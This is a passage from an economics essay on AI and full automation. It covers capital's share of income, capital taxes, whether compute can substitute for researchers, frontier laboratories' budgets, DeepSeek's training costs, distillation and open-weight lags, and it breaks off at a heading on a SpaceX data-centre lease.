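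The gap would then widen if some people saved more than others. Suppose everyone earns a 10% return on their capital each year, and one family reinvests 90% of its income while another, equally rich, reinvests half. Their fortunes grow by 9% and 5% a year, and after fifty years the first is about 6.5 times as large as the second. Rich people may also earn higher returns, since many fast-growing companies accept money only from large private investors. In the past, falling returns and rising wages limited this process. Under full automation, the main limits would be spending, bad luck and taxes.

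Full automation would also make it harder for young people and poor countries to catch up. Young people now build wealth by saving part of their wages, and poor countries have grown quickly by combining imported machines with their own underused workers. If labour lost its value, young people would depend on inheritance and poor countries would depend on the capital they already had.

### Tasks that stay bottlenecks

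Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, doubts that a nearly automated economy would look much like a fully automated one. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) divide production into tasks. Within each task, people and machines are perfect substitutes, so firms use whichever is cheaper. Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, which makes it hard to substitute one task for another. A surplus of one task can't make up for a shortage of another, so the scarcest tasks limit total output.

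If machines did a group of tasks perfectly and for nothing, output would rise by a factor of

[1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ))

where s is the group's share of spending and σ is the elasticity between tasks. Software accounts for about 2% of American output, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2% if σ is 0.5. Cognitive work that people could do remotely might account for a third. Automating all of it would raise output by 50% if σ is 0.5, and by just under a fifth if σ is 0.3.

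Automation raises capital's share of income by giving machines more tasks, but improvements in machines lower it by making the tasks they already do cheaper. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the proportion of tasks done by capital in American private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, while capital's share of income rose only from 35% to 42%. They used what they call a "heroic" method to get the task figures, which was to query ChatGPT's research tool.

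In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, capital's long-run share of income depends on what happens to the last few tasks. It rises to 100% if machines eventually do everything. If people must always do 3% of tasks, it falls to zero, because machines make everything else so abundant that buyers spend nearly all their money on what people do. If the human tasks dwindle but never quite disappear, capital's share is about 37%. If machines improve at the pace typical of American business, simulated growth in the three cases is indistinguishable for 75 years. If they improve at the pace of the computer industry, full automation leads to explosive growth by around 2060.

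This is a strong objection to treating 97% automation as almost the same as 100%. It is weaker against the claim about full automation, since Jones and Tonetti reach the same conclusion when no human task remains. Trammell and Patel's argument also requires only that machines can make an alternative buyers regard as close enough. For people to always insist on a human for a task, they would have to be willing to pay almost any price for it.

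### Wages when compute can do every job

If compute could do all valuable work, the limit that full automation would put on researchers' pay would apply to every worker. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, argued in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) that a person's wage would then approach the value of the compute needed to do the same job, because employing the person frees that compute for other work. People would still have jobs, but labour's share of income would approach zero because the supply of compute would keep growing and the number of workers would not.

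Based on Epoch AI's estimate of yearly costs at Colossus 2, the equivalent of one Nvidia H100 chip there would cost about $7,000 a year. If one of these could match a worker's yearly output, pay for that work could not stay far above $7,000. If it took ten, the limit would be about $70,000. Nobody knows how many it would take for most jobs, and the number falls as researchers make models more efficient.

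Wages could rise on the way to full automation and then fall, so early wage growth would be poor evidence against a later decline. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, modelled an economy in which machines can do a growing proportion of tasks. At first almost all the gain goes to workers, because they are scarce and the remaining tasks need them. Total wages later peak and then fall, while output keeps rising. In an example with ten units of capital for each unit of labour, a unit of capital earns as much as a unit of labour once machines can do ten-elevenths of tasks. Capital's share of income is then ten times labour's.

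Restrepo's limit also does not guarantee that wages will cover food and housing. In the table, perfect substitution left wages unchanged because the technology was fixed. If machines keep getting cheaper, a worker competing with them may earn too little to live on, even if the economy has become very rich.

### Whether capital could accumulate without limit

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income but disputes that the share would therefore reach 100%. Albrecht points out that people invest only while the return covers depreciation and compensates them for waiting. If returns eventually fall below that level, investment only replaces what wears out, and capital's share might settle at 60% or 70%.

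The production function supports his argument. Suppose capital is worth three years of output and earns a third of income, so its return before depreciation is about 11% a year. If the elasticity of substitution is 2, this return falls towards 3.7% as capital accumulates. But if depreciation is 5% and savers want another 3%, accumulation stops when the return reaches 8%, and capital's share of income is then only 46%. For that share to approach 100%, an elasticity above 1 is not enough, because machines must also stay productive enough to justify building more, however many there already are.

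Albrecht thinks AI makes this harder because rapid progress makes old equipment obsolete. Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that GPUs lose 30% of their value each year. If savers also need a 3% return to make waiting worthwhile, the return before depreciation would have to stay above 33% forever.

But a GPU loses value largely because next year's chip does more for the same money, which also raises the return on buying next year's chip. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, Trammell gave the example of a robot that could turn into a hundred robots within a year. Measured in robots, the return would be almost 10,000%, even if the price of a robot was falling fast. Fast depreciation therefore doesn't rule out unlimited accumulation, though Albrecht is right that Trammell and Patel need more than easy substitution to conclude that it would happen.

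In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz objects that Albrecht is studying how capital gradually replaces labour, when the scenario assumes that it already has. This answers the part of Albrecht's argument that depends on labour but not the part about depreciation, since even an economy run entirely by robots would have to replace worn-out robots before it could grow.

### Who would pay a tax on capital

Trammell and Patel's remedy is a global tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. Governments hesitate to tax the rich heavily partly because high taxes discourage work and enterprise, but this would matter much less if machines did both. The tax would have to be global because owners can move. An investor who sends all new investment abroad needs about a decade to have twice as much there as at home if capital earns 5% a year, but only a year if it earns 100%.

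They consider other taxes less effective against inequality. A tax on natural resources could raise no more than about 5% of world income, because that is all those resources earn. Taxes on large inheritances would probably discourage saving less than other taxes on capital, because people tend to care less about their heirs' money than their own. In an addition to the essay, they accept that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally, would be more efficient in a simple economy where output depends only on capital. But it would allow ownership to become ever more concentrated, and they want to spread power as well as income.

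Albrecht replies that workers may end up paying a capital tax. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, they invest less until the return before tax has risen enough to provide it. With less equipment, workers produce less and earn less. With an elasticity of 1, a capital share of a third and a 10% tax on capital income, the return before tax must rise by 11%, and in the long run wages and output both fall by about 5%. For every $100 of original output, workers lose $3.40 and the tax raises $3.20, so giving workers all the revenue would not quite make up for their lost wages.

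A global agreement would stop capital from moving abroad, but owners could still save less. Albrecht's calculation, however, assumes that savers respond completely, which would take many years. Owners of existing data centres can't unbuild them, so they would bear most of an unexpected tax at first.

The objection is strongest while wages are still a large part of income. Under full automation there would be few wages to lose, and the drawback of the tax would be slower growth, which Trammell and Patel accept. A capital tax could therefore harm workers if governments introduced it decades too early, but still be useful later. A consumption tax avoids much of this timing problem, and Trammell told Patel that a government could use the revenue from a broad consumption tax to buy shares and distribute them to everyone.

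Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind who took part in the same interview, sees a political advantage in distributing shares. People who live on a government payment depend on whoever is in power, while people who own shares have a property right. Choosing the shares is difficult, however, because today's leading AI company might be worthless by the time people need the income.

Mowshowitz thinks a small tax would be enough to give everyone a comfortable life in a world that rich. He does not mind if someone else owns a galaxy, but he worries that great wealth turns into political power.

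### Work that people want from people

Ben Thompson expects people to keep finding new work. In *AI and the Human Condition* (2026), published in his technology newsletter Stratechery, he notes that 81% of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and about 1% do now. Machines took over farming, food became cheap, and people moved into jobs nobody in 1810 could have imagined. He expects future jobs to depend on people's wish to deal with other people, for example in art, entertainment and courtship.

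Imas and his colleagues tested a version of this idea by offering people the chance to buy an art print and telling them that either a person or an AI had made it. Buyers offered much more for the human work when only one copy existed, but much less when there were 500. The number of copies made no difference to what they offered for the AI print. Buyers seem to have valued a connection with the artist, which mass production weakened. The result is encouraging for artists but is weak evidence of how much of their income people would spend on human-made work.

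Suppose machines produce everything except services that people want from other people, and workers receive all the money spent on those services. Labour's share of income then equals the share of income spent on them. If half of all income goes on consumption and 60% of consumption goes on human services, labour's share is 30%. If owners consume only a tenth of their income and invest the rest in machines, it falls to 6%. Trammell expects people who always want more machines to save the most, so their preferences would come to dominate spending.

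Trammell also doubts that people will run out of machine-made things to buy, because inventors have kept creating new products. An economist in medieval Mongolia who didn't foresee those products might have predicted that people would soon have enough horses, yurts and yoghurt and would then spend everything on singers, but spending on singers stayed tiny. Trammell relies on history to argue that new goods will appear, as Thompson does to argue that new jobs will. Both appeared in the past, but most of the new goods still needed workers, so we can't infer from history how people will divide their spending when new goods don't.

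### Owners, property and control

Thompson also finds it odd to imagine machines that can do everything but still obey the property laws of 2025. He expects that ideas about property would change considerably if everyone had plenty. He thinks it more realistic that people would lose control of such machines altogether.

Mowshowitz lists the assumptions that Trammell and Patel leave unstated. People must survive, remain the main owners of capital and be able to make sensible decisions in a world of minds much more capable than theirs. Governments must protect private fortunes of any size while still being able to tax them. He agrees that extreme inequality follows from these assumptions, but thinks several of them are likely to fail. If AI systems could own property, for instance, they might be much better investors than people and end up with nearly all of it.

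Trammell and Patel present their essay as exploring what follows if Piketty's model applies, so they can accept much of this. They do try to defend the assumption that democracy could survive, by arguing that workers gained political power only partly because production needed them. People can also have power because they can cause damage, and that ability might remain widespread. The researcher Jan Kulveit, whom Mowshowitz cites, expects people's capacity for violence to become as unimportant as their labour.

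These objections weaken the essay as a forecast of which families will be rich in 2150. They do not improve the prospects of people who depend on wages, because labour would lose its value whether the machines belonged to billionaires, governments or themselves.

### A test of whether production needs workers

A factory with no staff may still depend on many workers, because people made its machines, the machines' parts and the tools that made the parts. Trammell therefore uses the network-adjusted capital share, which is the part of each dollar spent on a product that goes to capital, added up across every stage of the supply chain.

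For product i, the calculation is

N_i = k_i + Σ_j (m_ij × N_j)

where N_i is the network-adjusted share, k_i is the part of each dollar that goes to the producer's own capital, and m_ij is the part that the producer spends on input j. Suppose a machine sells for $100. Its maker pays $20 in wages, keeps $30 for its own capital and spends $50 on parts. If 40% of the money spent on parts ultimately goes to capital, the machine's share is 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 50%. The maker's own accounts would show a split of 60% to capital and 40% to labour.

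A capital share of 100% would mean that no stage of production required paid work. If the product were also the equipment needed to make more of itself, its owners could expand production indefinitely without hiring anyone. Fully automating one product would not determine the labour share of the whole economy, because people might soon have enough of that product and spend their money on human services.

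Trammell says the share for American computers and electronics is stable at around 50%. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a set of indicators he helps run, described it in July 2026 as flat or slightly decreasing. The highest share in any industry was below its peak from earlier in the century, although the ordinary capital share for the whole economy was still rising. On this evidence, the industry that makes AI's hardware is not getting closer to running without people.

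The measure can also be misleading. National accounts usually count a company's profit as income from capital. If a chip designer with little competition doubled its prices, the share could rise even though the company's engineers worked as many hours as before. Economists would need to check that the amount of work had fallen too.

### Whether data centres are the right kind of capital

A data centre looks almost fully automated, with a payroll of perhaps 1% of its yearly cost, but labour also goes into making its equipment and buildings. Epoch AI puts the cost of a gigawatt of computing equipment at $8.5 billion a year, of which about $5.5 billion repays the price of the equipment and buildings. If half of that price originally went to workers, as the figure for electronics suggests, then around a third of the cost of compute pays for labour. Compute alone can't yet do all of that work,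 so the argument also depends on robots, and on factories that can build both compute and robots.

Together with a trained model, data centres supply what *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) calls artificial labour, which is one thing the argument requires. Artificial labour does tasks that would otherwise need workers, but investors can own it and build more of it. Ordinary machinery usually needs an operator, so more of it makes workers scarcer, whereas more artificial labour competes with workers directly in any task it can do.

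At Epoch's rate, owning and running all the AI data centres in its database would cost about $133 billion a year. That is still less than half a percent of American gross domestic product, while capital of all kinds earns at least a third of national income. Patel cites Jones's finding that spending on computing fell as a share of the economy even as the number of transistors grew at least a trillionfold, because each transistor became so cheap. AI may have changed this, since by Patel's account an H100 chip cost more to rent in mid-2026 than three years earlier.

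Data centres are also a poor way to hold a fortune for generations. An owner who spent all the income from a set of chips would have almost nothing left after six years. To keep a share of a growing economy, the owner would have to buy each new generation of chips and choose well among chips, robots and the companies that design them.

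## Can more compute replace researchers, and can followers catch up cheaply?

People who think funding decides who leads in AI and people who think talent does disagree about two factual questions. If compute can do the work of researchers, a company with enough money can buy its way to the frontier, and the people it hires matter less each year. If followers can match a leader's results at a small fraction of the cost, the money spent on being first buys only a short lead.

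### How laboratories divide their budgets

Epoch AI has broken down the costs of MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese companies that published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. The Anthropic figures come from press reports of its late-2025 projections and do not separate pay from other costs.

| Share of costs | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
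|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, with other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | – | 27% | 15% |
| Total costs | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

Compute took about 70% of the budget at Anthropic, 57% at MiniMax and 62% at Z.ai. For every dollar of pay, MiniMax spent about $3 on research compute and Z.ai about $2.50. Both companies' pay figures cover all staff, so the ratio of research compute to researchers' pay alone would be higher.

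Compute's share of costs is somewhat lower in Anthropic's 2026 filings. In the third quarter the company had revenue of about $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, so its costs were about $17.6 billion. Its compute bill of $9.86 billion was 56% of those costs, or 63% without the one-off charge for matching donations. In the first half of the year it spent about $9.7 billion on research, including about $6.5 billion on compute. If the research total includes pay, compute seems to have outweighed all other research costs by about two to one.

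The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's 2025 accounts public, and the Financial Times verified them. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had revenue of $13 billion and costs of $34 billion, and paid close to half of its costs to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. OpenAI also buys compute from other companies, so compute's full share of costs may well be higher. The reported figures do not include a payroll figure, but share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee. For a staff of roughly 4,000, that comes to $6 billion, or 18% of costs, before salaries.

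### What a budget share reveals

A budget share depends on both price and quantity, so these figures do not show that compute is what laboratories are short of. A household that spends far more on housing than on water is not necessarily short of housing.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that if a laboratory gets as much research as possible for its money, an input's share of the research budget equals the percentage by which research effort rises when the laboratory has 1% more of that input. Such a laboratory moves spending towards whichever input yields more research per extra dollar, until the last dollar spent on each yields the same. If compute takes two-thirds of the budget, 1% more compute raises research effort by about 0.67%, and 1% more work from researchers raises it by about 0.33%.

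Compute is therefore the larger input, but an extra dollar spent on chips would do no more good than one spent on people, assuming a laboratory can buy as much of each as it wants at the going price. American export controls kept DeepSeek from buying all the chips it wanted, so the share of its budget spent on compute would have understated how badly it needed them.

A share also describes only small changes from where a laboratory is now. To estimate what would happen if research labour became ten times as plentiful, the sort of change that AI researchers might bring, we need the elasticity of substitution. The table below assumes that compute and labour start with equal shares and that compute stays fixed.

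| Elasticity | Research effort with ten times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 times | no limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0.1 | 1.08 times | 1.08 times |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute were 0.1, a laboratory that hired many more researchers without adding chips would produce little more research, because they would all have to share the same chips.

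### Two models with opposite answers

The first and last rows are close to the two results in the best-known attempt to measure this elasticity, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025). The paper estimates staff numbers, staff pay, research compute and the cost of leasing that compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. It has 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024.

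Their first model treats research as a mixture of labour and raw compute. A laboratory that keeps its costs down will then follow the rule

ln(compute / staff) = elasticity × ln(wage / price of compute) + a constant.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity at 2.58, so compute and researchers look like strong substitutes.

The second model counts near-frontier experiments rather than raw compute. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so researchers have to test ideas at close to the size of the best current models, which keep growing. Whitfill and Wu assume that the number of such experiments a laboratory can run is proportional to its research compute divided by the compute in its training runs. The estimated elasticity of substitution is then −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and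 an elasticity of zero would make experiments and researchers perfect complements.

The difference comes from prices. If the price of a calculation halves while frontier models come to need twenty times as many calculations, an experiment at frontier scale costs ten times as much. If wages double over the same period, then relative to wages, a calculation costs a quarter of what it did and a frontier experiment costs five times as much. If laboratories also spend a growing share of their budgets on compute, that suggests compute and researchers are substitutes when compute is priced per calculation, because its relative price fell, but complements when it is priced per experiment, because its relative price rose. A growing compute share therefore fits both models and can't be used to choose between them.

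Whitfill and Wu do not choose between their models. They point out that the first has better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs should not have changed its result. They acknowledge that the second has a serious weakness. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, a ratio that The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, so the regression can't measure how laboratories responded to changes in that number. It tests only whether headcount moved with relative prices among companies with similar training runs, and finds that it did not. This result is weak evidence that compute and researchers are perfect complements.

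The assumed ratio may also be far off. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, in which final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and experiments used 90%. This wouldn't matter if the ratio were equally wrong every year, but nobody outside the laboratories knows whether it was.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) go further than the second model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that progress in methods depends only on experiment compute, so extra researchers, human or artificial, add nothing. They chose this assumption partly to simplify the calculation.

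### Research speed at Anthropic

A better test would be to make research labour suddenly abundant and observe the effect. Something like this may have happened at Anthropic, whose researchers now hand much of their work to AI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR measured this with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up, with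 a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what this implies for researchers. (She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Models improve because training runs get bigger and because methods get better. If only the improvement in methods has sped up, it must be two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Better methods require experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and the elasticity is 1, labour has to increase by the square of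 the speed-up, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she puts the current figure at perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

If compute has two-thirds of the weight, as Anthropic's research spending suggests, the square becomes a cube and the range becomes 8 to 27. If the elasticity were 0.5, extra labour alone could at most double research effort. Near-perfect complements are therefore very hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless the supply of experiments also grew unusually fast.

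More compute may have contributed to the acceleration of Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when researchers become more productive, their company has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once this extra compute is counted. He uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and was spending at a rate of about $13 billion a year in the first half of 2026. At constant prices, that threefold rise would by itself increase the pace of research by about 70% (3.2^0.45 = 1.7). Anthropic would need 2.6 times the labour to get the same increase without more compute. However, research compute was also growing before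 2025, and only growth beyond the earlier trend can explain an acceleration.

An elasticity around 1 fits these observations better than either of Whitfill and Wu's estimates. If labour and experiments were nearly perfect complements, AI assistance alone could not have achieved much. If they were strong substitutes, Anthropic could have used AI researchers to make up for a shortage of experiments, and would have had less reason to pay premium prices for short-term compute. This inference is loose, because the acceleration might be as small as 1.1 times.

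### Compute that does researchers' work

Research compute runs experiments, but it also runs the AI models that write code, plan experiments and analyse the results. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Compute can therefore replace researchers even if experiments can't. This may matter more for the division of income than the elasticity Whitfill and Wu tried to measure, because if compute supplies both the experiments and the thinking, the money goes to compute whatever the elasticity is.

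It is less clear how well compute replaces researchers. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test by METR based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors' labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. AI agents found the first gains much more cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Anthropic's models have, however, become better at choosing what to do next. When the company compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff, Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

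If AI became good enough at research, progress might keep accelerating with no additional chips or staff. A large stock of compute would then matter less than reaching that point first. Cunningham and colleagues find that this requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1: how much research effort improves efficiency, how much capability adds to research effort, and how much efficiency adds to capability. They put the first at about 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, and the third at 6.5. The second must then be more than 0.15, so each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

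Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity when its models had improved by about 16 points, which is 9% per point, compounded. This is too high, because engineers tend to overestimate such gains and labour is only part of research. If labour has a third of the weight, the figure falls to about 3%. But both figures are averages over more than a year, and the latest points are probably worth much more than the first.

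Other estimates are also near or below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give compute two-thirds of the weight in research, which cuts the benefit of extra AI labour to about a third and leaves it too weak to sustain an acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments and still finds a self-sustaining acceleration in only 49% of his simulations. The usual obstacle is that a fixed stock of chips can run only so many AI researchers. As AI researchers take on more kinds of task, the same chips have to cover more work, so each researcher must also need less compute to run. This efficiency requirement was the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations. On present evidence, progress still depends on buying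 more compute.

### Experiments that would settle the question

A laboratory could measure the elasticity directly by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying AI labour instead of human labour, or asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The changes would need to be large. Starting from equal shares, doubling labour raises research effort by 47% if the elasticity is 2.58 and by 41% if it is 1, and no manager can guess that precisely. Ten times the labour would multiply research effort by 4.6 and 3.2 respectively, a difference an experiment might detect.

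Ordinary company accounts would also help. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that companies track how much of their research spending goes on capital, how many researchers they employ and how they divide their compute. The most useful figure would be the split between compute that runs experiments and compute that runs AI researchers, but no laboratory publishes it. METR saw some relevant evidence, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

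### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covered

The best-known evidence for the talent view is DeepSeek's V3, an open-weight model released in December 2024 that competed with the leading American ones. DeepSeek reported that training it had cost $5.576 million, based on 2.79 million chip-hours at an assumed price of $2 an hour. It used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Meta had used 30.8 million chip-hours on its largest Llama 3.1 model, which came out five months earlier. DeepSeek achieved much of this saving by using only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters at each step and by doing many calculations at lower precision. In January 2025 it released R1, a version trained to reason step by step, and when investors took notice, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day.

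The $5.576 million was the price of leasing chips for the final training run. It excluded salaries and, according to DeepSeek's report, earlier research and experiments. If the final run took 10% of DeepSeek's research compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, the total for compute was nearer $56 million. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that buying DeepSeek's servers had cost far more, about $1.6 billion, though they served other purposes too.

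Dario Amodei of Anthropic responded in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older. In his view, training costs for a given capability were already falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, costs fall almost threefold in nine months, which accounts for a good part of DeepSeek's saving. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for export controls, but his account fits DeepSeek's own figures. DeepSeek had made training more efficient, slightly ahead of a trend that was lowering costs for all developers.

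### What Chinese followers spend

The accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai give a fuller idea of what it costs to follow the leading AI companies. MiniMax reported in June 2025 that the last stage of training its M1 model, which taught an existing model to reason, had cost $534,700. In the first nine months of that year, it spent $142 million on research compute, more than 260 times as much.

MiniMax was spending about $190 million a year on research compute and Z.ai about $370 million, compared with Anthropic's $4.1 billion. The two followers were therefore competing with 5–9% of Anthropic's research compute budget. That is cheap compared with leading, but far more than a university or typical start-up can afford, and the cost is rising with the cost of frontier training.

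Chinese laboratories also face limits that money does not remove. In January 2026 Z.ai released GLM-Image, an image generator it had trained entirely on Huawei chips, so Chinese hardware can support at least some kinds of training. But training an image generator takes much less compute than training a frontier language model, and Huawei's large data centre at Horinger has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

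### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Followers can also learn from the leader's models. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. The strong model's developer has already paid to discover which behaviour works, so the follower only has to copy it. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean named the method in 2015, and laboratories routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models.

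DeepSeek showed how effective it is to train a model on a stronger model's answers. It took a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba and trained one copy to reason by trial and error and another on answers from DeepSeek's R1. The copy trained on R1's answers solved 73% of the problems from a difficult American mathematics competition, compared with 47% for the other copy, and took much less compute to train. DeepSeek added that going beyond the current frontier might still require stronger models and more trial and error, since a model trained only on another model's answers has no obvious way to surpass it.

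In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Even at ten cents an exchange, that would have cost about $1.6 million, far less than any of the research budgets above. How much the exchanges improved the laboratories' models is unknown. A laboratory could measure the effect by training two copies of a model with the same budget, one with a stronger model's answers and one without, and repeating this at several sizes.

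If distillation explains much of the catching up, it weakens both views a little, because followers would need neither the leader's compute nor its researchers, though they would always need a leader's model to learn from. A leading laboratory can respond by detecting suspicious accounts, hiding its models' reasoning or keeping its best models for internal use, though it would lose some customers.

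### The open-weight lag

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best models overall, as measured by its capabilities index. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. The two figures differ partly because some of the earlier open-weight models came from American companies such as Meta. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and still some months behind.

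These lags may understate how far behind the followers are. Developers can tune a model to do well on published benchmarks, and distillation may copy performance on common tasks better than on unusual ones. Leading laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released. Comparing models several times a year on new tests that no developer has seen would show whether the followers' progress extends beyond the published benchmarks.

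The same lag in months also becomes a larger gap in capability when the leaders speed up. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, a follower seven months behind now trails by as much as one fourteen months behind used to.

### Whether efficiency gains reach small laboratories

Many people assume that better methods, which reduce the compute needed for a given result, help small laboratories as much as large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Earlier work had estimated that better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The group removed the main innovations of that period one by one from small models and found that they accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Including other innovations from the literature kept the total below a hundredfold.

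Most of the missing gain depended on model size. The group trained models of increasing size with the transformer and with the older design it replaced, and the transformer's advantage kept growing with compute. Including this effect, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain at the frontier, but a developer of small models had received only a fraction of it. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the result as efficiency growth of about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at frontier scale. Over four years, those rates compound to about fivefold and 39-fold.

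They illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals compute multiplied by either compute or the quality of methods, whichever is smaller. A laboratory with 10 units of compute and methods of quality 100 has a capability of 100 (10 × 10), and better methods would not increase it. With 100 units of compute, the same methods give 10,000. If progress worked this way, publishing every good idea would help only large laboratories.

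The real bias may be milder. Researchers at rich laboratories look for methods that work at large scale because they will use them there, while a laboratory short of chips has reason to look for other methods, as DeepSeek did. The handicap also depends on how far behind a laboratory is. Suppose a method's advantage rises with the fourth root of compute. A university with a ten-thousandth of the leader's compute gets a tenth of the benefit, while a follower with a tenth of the compute gets more than half. Scale-dependent methods could therefore exclude universities almost completely but only slightly hinder a follower such as MiniMax.

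How quickly a follower catches up depends on the rate of efficiency gains, which researchers know only roughly. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, changing some of the statistical assumptions could alter certain estimates almost tenfold. Published estimates include threefold a year for the first stage of training and tenfold a year for all stages together. The table shows how long a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute would need to reach the leader's present level, assuming it can use all the same methods. The last column uses an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year.

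| Efficiency gain per year | With fixed compute | With compute growing 3.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 years | 1.4 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 1.0 year |
| 10-fold | 1.0 year | 8 months |

The average lag for Chinese models, seven months, is shorter than any of these. Either efficiency is improving very fast, or followers have more compute than their budgets suggest, or they are getting something from the leaders besides published methods. The last column also shows how much a follower depends on buying its own chips. If efficiency triples each year, a follower that stopped adding chips would take twice as long to reach the same level.

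The same Epoch AI article suggests that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may be better training data. That would make distillation more important, because a strong model's answers are high-quality data that a follower can buy cheaply. Researchers could separate the two effects by training models with old and new methods, on old and new data, at budgets from a few thousand dollars to many millions. Laboratories could help by disclosing the training compute of their recent models, because reliable figures have been scarce since 2024.

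## Do data-centre owners earn back their investment?

A lease between SpaceX and Anthropic comes close to a natural test of this question. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, acquired the Colossus data centres in Memphis when it merged with his AI laboratory xAI in February 2026. It has plenty of computing infrastructure, but its Grok models trail the leaders. Since May 2026 it has earned money from a rival's success by leasing chips to Anthropic, which has one of the strongest models but owns almost no infrastructure.

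### The SpaceX lease

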